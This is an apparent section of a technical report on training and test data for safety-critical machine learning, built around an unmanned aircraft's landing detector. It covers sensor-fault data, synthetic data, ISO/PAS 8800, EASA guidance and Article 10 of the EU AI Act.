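Even correct, carefully kept recordings contain few examples of sensor failure, because sensors usually work. Banks and Ashmore therefore want training data to address robustness behaviours (D5), meaning what the system should do when its inputs are faulty, extreme or unusual. They warn that a system with requirements only for normal conditions can become unsafe in abnormal ones.

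Data from normal operation don't determine how a network will behave when a sensor fails. In most recorded landings, the landing detector's four inputs agree: height is near zero, airspeed is falling and Vert_Acc shows a jolt. One network might by chance learn to rely on height and another on the jolt. Both would classify these landings correctly, so testing on similar landings would not reveal the difference. But if the altimeter stuck at 0 feet in flight, the network that relied on height would report Landed in mid-air.

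Robust data contain examples of abnormal conditions labelled with the right answers, whereas a robust model gives a stable output when its inputs change slightly. A team has to check for both, because a network that always output In_Air would be stable but useless, and training on examples of a failed altimeter does not guarantee that the output will stay the same when airspeed changes by half a knot.

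### Which faults belong in the data?

Banks and Ashmore describe sensors that give no reading, a plausible but wrong reading, or an impossible one. With three types of fault and four inputs, the number of cases grows quickly:

| Inputs that fail together | Choices of inputs | Combinations of fault types | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Two | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| Three | 4 | 27 | 108 |
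| Four | 1 | 81 | 81 |

Banks and Ashmore suggest that one failed input might be a reasonable case to prepare for and that three simultaneous failures would be unreasonable, but they do not discuss two. Their rule is based on the number of failed inputs, although one equipment failure can remove several inputs. Both accelerations come from the same inertial navigation unit, so 9 of the 54 double faults need only one breakdown. Half of the triple faults include both accelerations, so they need only two. A shared power supply could remove all four inputs at once.

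Several inputs can also be wrong when nothing is broken. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) note in *UAV-SEAD*, a dataset of drone flights, that distance sensors can misread height over reflective surfaces such as water, and that vibration adds noise and bias to accelerometer readings. Landing on a rough, flooded airstrip could cause both problems.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a better way to choose cases than counting failed inputs. Engineers list the ways each piece of equipment can fail, trace the effects on the system, and rate how serious and how likely each failure is. Suppose the navigation unit, which supplies both accelerations, fails on 1 landing in 10,000, while the altimeter, which supplies height, and the air data computer, which supplies airspeed, each fail independently on 1 in 1,000. (These rates, and the other landing-detector readings and rates in this section, are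 invented.) Losing both accelerations is then 100 times as likely as losing height and airspeed together, although each case involves two failed inputs.

Accident reports are another source of cases. Abbaspour and colleagues describe Adver-City, a simulated driving dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from real accident reports. For the landing detector, one case based on the Watchkeeper crash could be turbulence combined with a doubtful altimeter reading.

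### What is the right answer when a sensor fails?

The fault analysis must also establish the correct labels for faulty data. In Banks and Ashmore's example, an aircraft is landing and every input indicates this except height, which reads 100 feet. The label should be Landing because it should describe the aircraft rather than the faulty reading. For other faults, the correct label is unclear.

| Fault | What the network receives | What the aircraft is doing | Suitable label |
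|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter stuck at 100 feet | Height 100 feet, other inputs typical of a landing | Landing | Landing |
| Altimeter stuck at 0 feet | Height 0 feet, airspeed 90 knots, little acceleration | Flying | In_Air |
| Air data computer sends an impossible value | Airspeed 900 knots, other inputs typical of a parked aircraft | Standing on the strip | Landed |
| Navigation unit dead | No accelerations, height 2 feet, airspeed 45 knots | Rolling on the strip or flying just above it | None of the four |

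The dead navigation unit shows that the high-level requirement is incomplete, because it gives the detector no output for cases where the aircraft's state can't be determined. Labelling each example with the aircraft's true state would create contradictions that no classifier could resolve. The team could add a fifth output, Unknown, but the designers of the whole system, rather than the people labelling the recordings, would then have to decide what the aircraft should do when it receives that output.

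Missing readings need particular care because an ordinary neural network requires a number for every input. If the software fills in a missing height with 0, the network receives the height of an aircraft on the ground. A separate input that marks whether the height is valid distinguishes the two cases.

Fault examples, such as a height of 9,999 feet, will also fail the format checks designed for normal data. The team should store these examples separately, with their own schema, so that routine cleaning doesn't delete them.

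### Making examples of faults

Real examples of faults and unusual conditions are scarce. Kabaoglu and Sariel collected logs from 1,396 real flights, lasting over 52 hours in total, without injecting any faults. About two and a half hours of the logs contained anomalies, including 26 minutes of altitude problems. Another 141 flights showed abnormal behaviour that could not be reliably classified. The labels mark periods of interest but not the exact moment an anomaly began, which developers of a landing detector would need to know.

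Some teams create faults in flight. For *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026), researchers flew an autonomous aircraft normally and then introduced a controlled fault in one rotor. Some of the missions included descent and landing. These flights provide much better evidence than a simulation, but they took place in calm wind over an open field, so the data do not show how the same fault would appear in strong wind.

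Developers can also make examples artificially:

- Fault injection puts a fault into a recording or a simulation. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025), for instance, simulates sensors stuck at their minimum or maximum value.
- Augmentation alters real examples in ways that keep the label true, such as adding a little sensor noise.
- Simulation calculates readings from a model of the aircraft, its sensors and the weather.
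- A generative model imitates recordings, as Banks and Ashmore's tool does.

Fault injection is the easiest way to represent a dead altimeter. Removing the heights from 1,200 recordings gives as many examples, each with a label that can be checked against the video. But this works only if the fault would not have changed the flight. A light-aircraft pilot can land by eye, but the unmanned aircraft may use its altimeter to decide when to raise its nose before touchdown. A wrong height could then cause a harder landing and change the accelerations. Editing the recorded heights would not reproduce that effect, but a simulator that runs the aircraft's control software could.

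In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated such knock-on effects for the engine of a Cessna 172. They used FMEA to design 19 faults. Each fault changes a physical quantity, such as the amount of oil lost, and the simulator calculates the sensor readings from it. When the oil overheats, for example, it becomes thinner and its pressure falls. Adding 20 degrees to only the temperature reading would leave the pressure normal, so a network could learn a pattern that the real fault would not produce.

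The classifier achieved an F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are correct, of 96.2% across the 19 faults and normal operation. The training and test flights came from the same simulator, and the method compared each flight with a fault-free copy that had identical sensor noise, which nobody can obtain for a real aircraft. The result shows that the method can tell the simulated faults apart, but not that it can diagnose a real engine.

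### How a generator can enlarge a gap

The generative tool in Banks and Ashmore's example is a riskier source of rare cases. *TailBooster* (2026) explains that generative models learn mainly from the regions where most of the data lie, so they produce too few extreme values even when they match the overall distribution well.

Only 24 of the 1,200 recordings, or 2%, are smooth landings on wet ground. If the tool generates 12,000 more landings and only 1% are of this kind, the dataset gains 120 smooth wet-ground landings, but their share falls to 1.1%. All 120 would also derive from the same 24 recordings. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) cites a similar concern about data on people, that generated examples of minority groups may be "caricatures".

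*When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) measured how adding generated images to the training data affects a classifier of cat and dog breeds. Gupta and Brown cut eight breeds to 20 or 50 training photographs each, which left the classifier 12.8 percentage points less accurate on those breeds than on the others. Adding 500 images per breed from FastGAN, a generator trained only on the few real photographs, widened the gap to 15.4 points. For the breeds with 20 photographs, the FastGAN images formed tight clusters away from the real ones. Images from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a large image collection, narrowed the gap to 11.1 points, but with only three training runs the improvement could be chance.

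This supports Banks and Ashmore's concern that a generator amplifies bias, at least when it learns from very few examples. Their tool could have the same problem with rare landings, unless it also uses knowledge of how aircraft and sensors behave.

Filtering out generated examples that look wrong can make the training data worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that filters based on limited real data tend to discard valid but rare cases along with the bad ones. For example, a filter might reject a generated landing with three bounces only because no pilot in the recordings bounced three times.

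### Checking synthetic data against recordings

Banks and Ashmore call for synthetic data to match real-world expectations in both form and meaning. For a landing simulator, the team could check this as follows:

1. Set aside some recorded landings before adjusting the simulator.
2. Simulate those landings with the same strip, wind, weight and speed, and compare the size of the jolt, its duration and the fall in airspeed.
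3. Reproduce sensor faults on the ground, for example by pointing the altimeter at wet gravel or disconnecting it, and compare its output with the simulated fault.
4. Train one network with the synthetic data and one without, then test both on recordings that neither has used.

The ground tests are necessary because a simulator can reproduce normal landings accurately and still simulate faults inaccurately. Wei and colleagues checked that their simulated faults were consistent with physics; for example, an engine failure caused a rapid loss of height. This check would reveal large errors, but it is weaker than a comparison with a real broken engine.

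Generated examples also need a check for copying. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection*, divide the average distance between a generated image and its closest reference image by the average distance between random pairs of real images. A ratio near 0 means the generator is making near-copies, and a ratio near 1 means its images differ from their references about as much as real images differ from one another. A high ratio alone does not guarantee quality, because nonsensical images also differ greatly from the reference images.

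Synthetic data can look realistic and still make a system worse in real conditions. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added fog to clear driving images using the physics of light scattering. People preferred the results to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. But when a detector was trained on this fog and then fine-tuned on real fog at the usual learning rate, the synthetic training harmed its performance on real fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated fog dataset, comes with advice to validate any result on real measurements before relying on it in real fog.

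Synthetic examples may also be too easy. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, generated images of injuries for a system that helps robots assess casualties. They picked about 50 good images from each of several generators and gave them to classifiers trained on augmented real images. The classifiers' recall (the share of each class they correctly identified) was 11% to 45% higher on the generated images than on matched real ones. The generated injuries tended to be clean and well lit, without the dirt and awkward camera angles of the real photographs.

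### Do synthetic rare cases help with real ones?

Results from 2025 and 2026 range from large gains to clear harm. Two of the most encouraging came from models trained without real examples of the rare condition. *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025) added known fault signatures to data from electric motors. Its classifier separated healthy from faulty motors with 100% accuracy and identified the fault type with 85% accuracy, matching or exceeding models trained on more than 100 labelled examples. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) converted clear driving images to fog, rain, snow and night. On real images of those conditions, the resulting model scored 78.57% for overlap between the regions it marked and the correct ones, improving on the model it started from.

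The other experiments compared results on real test images with and without synthetic data:

| Experiment | Measure | Comparison | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang, damaged insulators | F1 | 0.615 (real data only) | 0.739 |
| Mohamed and Huang, objects in fog | Mean average precision, from 0 to 1 | Real fog only | Up to 0.0117 higher |
| Gupta and Brown, rare breeds | Accuracy | 81.0% (real data only) | 77.8% with FastGAN, 82.7% with Stable Diffusion |
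| Zhang and colleagues, defective welds | Average recall | 80.5% (ordinary augmentation) | 77.8% with the best generator |

Wang and Wang had only 104 real training images, and they estimate that their synthetic images were worth four to five times as much real data. Mohamed and Huang got their small gain only after raising the fine-tuning learning rate tenfold.

Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing the generators with AugMix, an ordinary augmentation method that combines simple image changes. No generator beat AugMix consistently across five injury tasks. In one set of experiments, the generators' results ranged from 32.6 percentage points better than AugMix to 26.9 points worse. The dataset had only 362 images, so no single figure is reliable. However, the welding results came from a much larger collection and support the same conclusion.

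Whether added data helps seems to depend largely on where its variety comes from. The motor researchers knew what trace a fault leaves, so they could add it deliberately. Zhang and colleagues point out that a few examples don't give a generator enough information to determine which variations matter. Wang and Wang's success is a partial exception, but they used a large general-purpose image generator and had people reject bad images. They also kept the images closest to the average for each type of damage, which may have helped on typical damage while removing unusual forms.

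For the landing detector, the team should therefore prefer injected sensor faults and a physical simulator to the generative tool. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of fault prediction, reports that the gains from simulated faults grow as real data become scarcer.

Developers have to find the right amount of synthetic data by testing. Zhang and colleagues tried between one and ten synthetic images per real one, and the best ratio differed for each of three generators. Too many fault examples could also do harm. If the altimeter were broken in half of the training landings, the network would learn to give the altimeter's reading little weight, and it might do worse on the vast majority of landings, where the altimeter works.

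### Faults that nobody listed

No dataset can include every fault. Even the 255 combinations counted earlier ignore when a fault begins, how large it is and how long it lasts. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022) accepts this in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, known as SCSC-153B, which describes capturing all relevant situations in data as difficult, if not impossible. Its solution is to build protection around the model. Three of its objectives are especially relevant:

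- Tolerate failures in the equipment that supplies the inputs (ARC1-1). Software can monitor the equipment's health and replace a faulty reading with the last good one, a safe constant or a value derived from another sensor.
- Tolerate inputs inconsistent with the training data (ARC1-2). A monitor can compare each input with the minimum and maximum in the data, measure its distance from the nearest example, or check whether several separately trained models disagree.
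- Tolerate wrong outputs (ARC1-5). In one design, a safety switch chooses between the model and a conventional program that performs less well but is always safe.

SCSC says these objectives rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use". It published a fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in February 2024.

In the landing detector, simple checks for missing and impossible values would catch 8 of the 12 single faults. Catching the other four, in which one input is plausible but wrong, requires comparing inputs. For example, a height of exactly 100 feet for ten seconds is suspicious if airspeed has fallen to zero. Training examples of these four faults are the most valuable, because a monitor is most likely to miss them.

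The team has to design the monitor and the data together. If the training data include fault examples with a height of 9,999 feet, a monitor that takes its limits from those data will accept 9,999 as normal. The team should set the limits from normal recordings instead. Replacing missing values can also create a new fault. If the altimeter fails at 40 feet and the monitor keeps supplying the last good reading, the network will still receive 40 feet after touchdown. The training data should therefore include the values the monitor substitutes for missing readings.

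Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose faults occur on 1 landing in 2,000, and a monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1 normal landing in 1,000. In 100,000 landings, it would flag about 48 of the 50 faulty landings and about 100 normal ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. If each alarm switched control to a poor fallback, the monitor could add more risk than it removed.

The fallback has to be safe for this particular aircraft. A fallback that always answers In_Air would prevent a false report of landing, but an aircraft that never registers touchdown might not brake before the end of the strip. A conventional program could report Landed after airspeed has stayed below 10 knots for several seconds. Banks and Ashmore warn that such protection could cancel out the benefits of machine learning. The network is worth having only if it does better than this rule on ordinary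 landings, for example by recognising touchdown early enough to brake on a short strip.

Data recorded during alarms can also improve the dataset. SCSC-153B calls for systems to keep the information developers need for later updates (ARC2-2). If the aircraft saves its raw sensor readings and video whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the team can find out what happened, label the recording and add real faults to the training data.

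## How do road-vehicle and aviation standards turn the criteria into checks?

Developers have to convince an assessor that they collected, labelled and checked their data adequately, and both need agreed rules for judging this. Carmakers have had such rules since December 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800. The equivalent aviation documents were still drafts in late 2026.

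### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of mass-produced road vehicles, other than mopeds. A publicly available specification (PAS) needs less agreement than a full international standard. The document focuses mainly on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks (ISO, 2024). ISO has since marked it for revision. ISO (2026) lists a proposed second part, on general requirements, as abandoned on 16 March.

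Under the specification, engineers plan, build and maintain a dataset much as they would software. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describe six stages:

1. Requirements: developers derive these from the safety requirements on the AI system and from its operational domain.
2. Design: they decide which data to record, simulate or augment, and what background information each record needs.
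3. Implementation: they collect, generate and label the data.
4. Verification: they check the dataset against its requirements.
5. Validation: they find out whether it suits its intended use in realistic scenarios.
6. Maintenance: they update it as conditions change.

For the landing detector, stage 4 would include counting the landings in each combination of surface, wetness, wind and slope. At stage 5, the team would ask whether landings by a light aircraft are the right data for an unmanned one.

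*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), gives an example of the specification in use and summarises what developers must do with data. They define a lifecycle, identify the properties that matter for safety, and analyse what the dataset might lack and how that could violate a safety requirement. They then write dataset requirements that prevent or reduce each shortcoming, and link these to the safety requirements on the AI system. None of these steps sets a minimum dataset size or a maximum error rate, so developers have to choose and justify those numbers themselves.

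### Nine properties and nine areas

ISO/PAS 8800 has nine dataset safety properties. Banks and Ashmore also have nine areas, but the equal count is a coincidence and the two lists match only roughly. The middle column below summarizes the evidence that Abbaspour and colleagues look for under each property.

| Property | Evidence for it | Closest area |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks or a measured label error rate | D4 (correctness), D6 (self-consistency) |
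| Completeness | Coverage targets, or checks for missing background information | D3 (sufficiency), D5 (robustness) |
| Correctness | Signs that the data match the real thing they record | D4 |
| Independence | A rule for splitting the data, and a search for leaks between the parts | None |
| Integrity | Protection against corruption and processing errors | Partly D4 |
| Representativeness | A comparison of the data with the operating conditions | D2 (bias) |
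| Temporality | A policy on ageing, drift and updates | None |
| Traceability | Records from which others can reconstruct how a team used the data | Partly D1 (intent of requirements) |
| Verifiability | Objective procedures and results that a machine can check | D9 (verifiability) |

Independence and temporality cover leakage into the test data and data going out of date, which none of the nine areas addresses. Integrity and traceability include much of what Banks and Ashmore set aside as meta-considerations. Traceability here concerns the dataset's history. The link from data to safety requirements, which is central to D1, falls under the separate requirement in Hawkins's summary.

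No property specifically covers self-consistency. Checks on label accuracy would find some contradictions, but they would miss the smooth wet landing because its label is right. No property covers compatibility with the target computer (D8) either, but the specification addresses it under system design, where developers must assess how the development computer differs from the one in the vehicle.

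### Using safety analysis to find what is missing

Engineers already have methods for working out how a machine could fail. ISO/PAS 8800 recommends safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation, and Abbaspour and colleagues compare four methods for doing it. The landing-detector findings in the table are invented.

| Method | How it works | What it might find | Weakness |
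|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Apply guidewords such as "No", "Less" and "Wrong" to each part of the dataset | "No" applied to strong wind: there are no landings on wet gravel in strong wind | Slow, and dependent on expert judgement |
| Fault tree analysis (FTA) | Start from a hazard and work back to its causes | A false report of Landed, because the network trusted a stuck altimeter, because no example had one | Needs somebody to name the hazard first |
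| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Start from each component or processing step and work forward to the effects | A script fills in missing heights, so the network never learns what a dead altimeter looks like | Can miss failures that interact |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, then for what could lead to them | The aircraft brakes in mid-bounce, because labellers started Landed at first contact | Produces many scenarios that are hard to rank |

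The methods are useful because they give a reason for each dataset requirement. An assessor who asks why the landing data include a stuck altimeter can follow the fault tree up to the hazard. However, the methods can still miss conditions that nobody listed, because engineers can apply "More" to grass height only if it is on the list.

### What does a count of 10,000 images prove?

Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the checking stages with a driver-assistance system that assigns each part of a camera image to a class such as "pedestrian". They write three dataset requirements:

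- The real-world test dataset has at least 2,200 frames.
- The training and validation datasets have at least 10,000 images, all of them fully annotated.
- Annotated pedestrians are no more than 70% hidden.

Reviewers first check that each requirement is clear, feasible and linked to a requirement above it. The next method is to divide possible datasets into groups that should give the same result and test examples from each group. Fully annotated datasets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 images pass, while those of 9,000, 7,500 and 5,000 fail, as does a dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated. Abbaspour and colleagues test the 70% limit with values around it. Values of 69.8%, 69.9% and 70.0% pass, while 70.1% and 70.2% fail. A recorded value of exactly 70.0% also fails if the labeller measured it incorrectly.

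These examples test the checking procedure more than they test any dataset, and they do not test it completely. None of the seven datasets has 9,999 or 10,000 images, so a program that wrongly required "more than 10,000" would still give the expected answer for all seven.

Even if the procedure is sound, a dataset that passes could still omit important cases. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 10,000 images in less than six minutes, so a single drive down one street could meet the requirement if every frame were annotated. The 70% limit is a maximum, so a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would also pass. The limit also excludes a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car, even though a driver would want the system to notice that child. There may be a good reason for the limit, such as unreliable labels for barely visible people, but the worked case does not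 give one.

Verification can confirm that the count is at least 10,000, but whether 10,000 is the right count depends on what the number was meant to achieve. Abbaspour and colleagues require reviewers to confirm that the volume is statistically adequate for the operational domain, but they show no calculation. The landing detector's 3,000 failure-free test landings are easier to defend because the number follows from a stated failure rate and confidence level. An assessor who disputes either value can recalculate the number.

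The last method, error guessing, comes closer to validation. Specialists use their experience to name a likely failure, then look for real or simulated examples of it. Abbaspour and colleagues choose the example of a system that mistakes shadows for obstacles, but by the end of the worked case the failure is that harsh lighting hides pedestrians. These two failures need separate images, because the first makes a car brake unnecessarily and the second makes it miss a person.

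### Verifiability and conformity to standards

A data requirement is verifiable (D9) if someone can check it with a procedure that ends in a clear pass or fail. "At least 10,000 images" is easy to check this way, but there is no such procedure for "The dataset does not contain bias". Verifiability depends as much on a requirement's wording as on its subject. One safety requirement in Hawkins's BSI example is that, where there is no stop sign, the system "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that false detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, but a literal reader could pass a system that makes them in 98% of frames.

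Teams may write the requirements that are easiest to check. Abbaspour and colleagues examined how well the published descriptions of four real-world driving datasets (KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X) documented the nine properties. All four had explicit evidence for correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but none had it for accuracy, completeness, representativeness, independence or temporality. These datasets are research benchmarks that predate ISO/PAS 8800, so nobody should expect them to conform to it. Still, a developer who reuses one gets good records of sensor calibration but little evidence that the data cover the roads where the car will drive.

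Conformity to standards (D7) means that the data follow the rules the project has adopted, whether its own, such as a schema or a labelling guide, or external ones. Data can conform and still be wrong if a rule is wrong, as labels would be if they all followed the braking rule for Landed. Likewise, conformity to ISO/PAS 8800 is evidence that a team defined a lifecycle, analysed its dataset and linked its requirements. An assessor can confirm that these worthwhile activities took place, but a team can complete all of them and still choose the wrong number of images.

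### German road signs for a British car

The BSI example shows more clearly than the Qualcomm one what happens when tidy requirements are applied to real data. Hawkins, also the first author of AMLAS, describes a system that must recognise stop signs on British roads. The safety requirements include detecting a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and placing it within 1.2 metres of its true position. For the data, Hawkins uses the four properties from AMLAS (relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness) instead of the nine from ISO/PAS 8800.

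The available dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, all from German roads. It does not fit the five data requirements very well, and the team deals with each mismatch differently:

| Data requirement | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | A different camera took them | Accept them, because performance is comparable and resolution identical |
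| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Some are not | Remove those images |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something partly hides it | Labellers make mistakes | Train the labellers and check a random sample |
| Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of examples | Some wildlife warnings are rare, and speed limits are too common | Merge the wildlife signs into one class and use fewer speed limits |
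| Every viable combination of conditions appears | There is too little heavy rain | Add synthetic images |

Some of these responses are convincing. Merging the wildlife signs makes sense if the car should react the same way to all of them. But this changes the requirement, because the individual signs still don't appear in equal numbers, and the team should record it as a change.

Even with the German signs removed, the dataset would lack the many British signs that do not exist in Germany. It would still meet the relevance requirement, since every remaining sign may exist in Britain. The balance requirement should expose the gap because it refers to every sign in the UK regulations, which define hundreds, while the dataset has only 43 classes. The camera check is also incomplete. Hawkins notes that the images should reflect the camera's position on the vehicle, but the reasons for accepting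 them cover only performance and resolution.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The conditions are four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Including each of the 43 classes once in every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the dataset contains. Ruling out impossible combinations would reduce the total, but adding some images of heavy rain would not show that the other combinations are present.

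Hawkins offers the example as an illustration, and it is still useful because it is open about mismatches. It shows that much of the argument lies in the justifications, which an assessor has to read and judge, and little in the pass marks.

### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of conventional aircraft systems as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side through tests, each of which checks the stage opposite. EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) extends the V to a W. Developers work down from requirements through data management to training, then up to a check of the trained model. They go down again to convert the model for the aircraft's computer and install it, then up through tests of the installed version. The second descent matters for D8 because a model that worked on the developers'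 machines may behave differently after conversion.

The paper is non-binding guidance made up of numbered objectives. Under objective DA-03, developers define the range of each operating condition for the machine-learning part and trace it to the range for the whole system. The two ranges can differ. For example, if the unmanned aircraft may land in winds of up to 25 knots, the developers might restrict the network to winds of up to 20 knots, where it performs well. In exceptional cases, they can extend the network's range beyond the system's, for instance by including landings at 30 knots to improve performance near the 25-knot limit.

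The most important objective for data (DA-04) has developers write requirements on eight subjects:

- relevance to the intended use
- the origin of the data
- the labelling process
- format, accuracy and resolution
- traceability through every processing step
- protection against corruption
- completeness and representativeness
- independence between the training, validation and test data

Much of this list covers data handling, which the nine areas leave out. It probably has this focus because EASA starts from ED-76A, an existing standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases, where a corrupted or outdated value can be dangerous. Resolution is also a useful addition. An altimeter that reports height to the nearest 10 feet may be accurate and reliable, but its readings cannot show whether the wheels are 1 foot above the runway or on it.

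*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American approaches by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points to two further objectives (DM-07 and DM-08) under which developers verify the data once the requirements are written. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write from the perspective of companies that would have to comply. Like ISO/PAS 8800, EASA's objectives leave the developer to set the numbers.

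### Where the aviation rules stood in late 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says the proposal covers data-driven systems that assist people (Level 1 in EASA's scheme) or work in a team with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*), and a second proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

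EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 (advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent). In early December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed the document as "Proposed".

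If a remote operator supervises each landing and can step in, the landing detector might count as Level 2, which the November 2025 proposal covers. If the aircraft brakes in response to the network's output before anyone could react, Level 3 seems the better fit, and the developers would have only draft guidance to work from.

Industry is writing its own standard, which should eventually give companies an accepted way to meet such rules. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are producing it through a joint committee formed in 2019, so it has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication and reported that the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. By late October 2026, the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE's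 *WG-114* page gave 31 December as the target. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so the first companies to apply the standard may have to do so without them.

### How each sector matches the evidence to the risk

Banks and Ashmore give no way to grade their nine areas by risk, and the two sectors have filled this gap differently.

For cars, risk affects the data requirements mainly through the performance target. In the BSI example, engineers use the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 to decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They turn this into a requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames, then derive the data requirements from it. A more dangerous function would get a stricter target and therefore need better data. The data activities in Hawkins's summary of ISO/PAS 8800 do not vary with risk.

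This works only if the calculation behind the target is right. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, sees each in 20 frames, and stops if it detects the sign in any one of them. If it misses 5% of frames at random, the chance of missing a sign in all 20 is negligible. But if the misses all come from 5 signs covered in snow, the car misses those signs in every frame and fails to stop. The car detects signs in 95% of frames in both cases, so a dataset that is adequate for meeting the target may not be adequate for keeping the risk acceptable.

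Aviation grades the evidence directly, using the same levels as DO-178C, of which A is the strictest. In the draft of ED-324, the effect of a failure on safety determines which objectives developers must meet and which documents they must produce. EASA expects data requirements could be stricter at higher levels. It also applies the principle of grading by risk to AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise it needs approval, to a degree that depends on the risk. By that reasoning, the tool that generates artificial landings would need approval, because nobody can check 12,000 of them against real events.

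Aviation also limits the levels at which machine learning can be used, which the car specification does not appear to do. The first issue of ED-324 will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and only up to Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's initial position also excludes machine learning at Levels A and B, and does not let developers claim a lower level merely because the network is one part of a larger system. The US Federal Aviation Administration has started lower, at Level D. Its early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the recommendations. Collins had to describe how it collected and prepared the training data as part of the agreed evidence.

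A ceiling is blunt but reasonable, because it is hard to say how much data would be enough for the most dangerous functions. It could well exclude the landing detector. If the safety assessment found that a false report of Landed could bring the aircraft down on people, the detector would belong at Level A or B, and better data alone would not make it eligible. The developers would have to redesign the system so that a wrong answer from the network could do less harm, for example by having a conventional program confirm touchdown before the aircraft acts on the network's report.

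## What do lawmakers, medical regulators and general data-quality standards require?

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes several of the same criteria legal requirements for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of these systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must meet the requirements.

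The wording of Article 10 could affect the landing detector's developers only indirectly, because most of the Act does not apply directly to aviation. The EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA's proposals are part of that work.

### Article 10, phrase by phrase

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and gaps. All four criteria are judged against the system's intended purpose. The Act doesn't define these terms. The table gives a reasonable reading of each, with an invented example of software that sorts applications for nursing jobs in Lisbon.

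| Phrase | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data concern the task | The applications are for nursing jobs, not sales jobs |
| Sufficiently representative | The people and conditions resemble those the system will meet, closely enough for its purpose | Nurses who trained abroad appear often enough for the software to learn from their applications |
| Free of errors, to the best extent possible | Values and labels are true, as far as anyone can manage | Somebody has corrected qualifications that a scanner misread |
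| Complete, to the best extent possible | Nothing the purpose calls for is missing | Career breaks appear in the records instead of blank years |
| In view of the intended purpose | The standard depends on what the system is for | Data good enough for suggesting whom to interview may not be good enough for rejecting people |

A recital quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu applies the same criteria to labels. Article 10 also requires data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

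The qualifiers allow for what engineers can achieve in practice. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, without qualification. Few large datasets could have met that standard, given that the 2021 audit of ImageNet estimated that almost 6% of its labels were wrong. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed the phrase "appropriately vetted for errors", according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act*.

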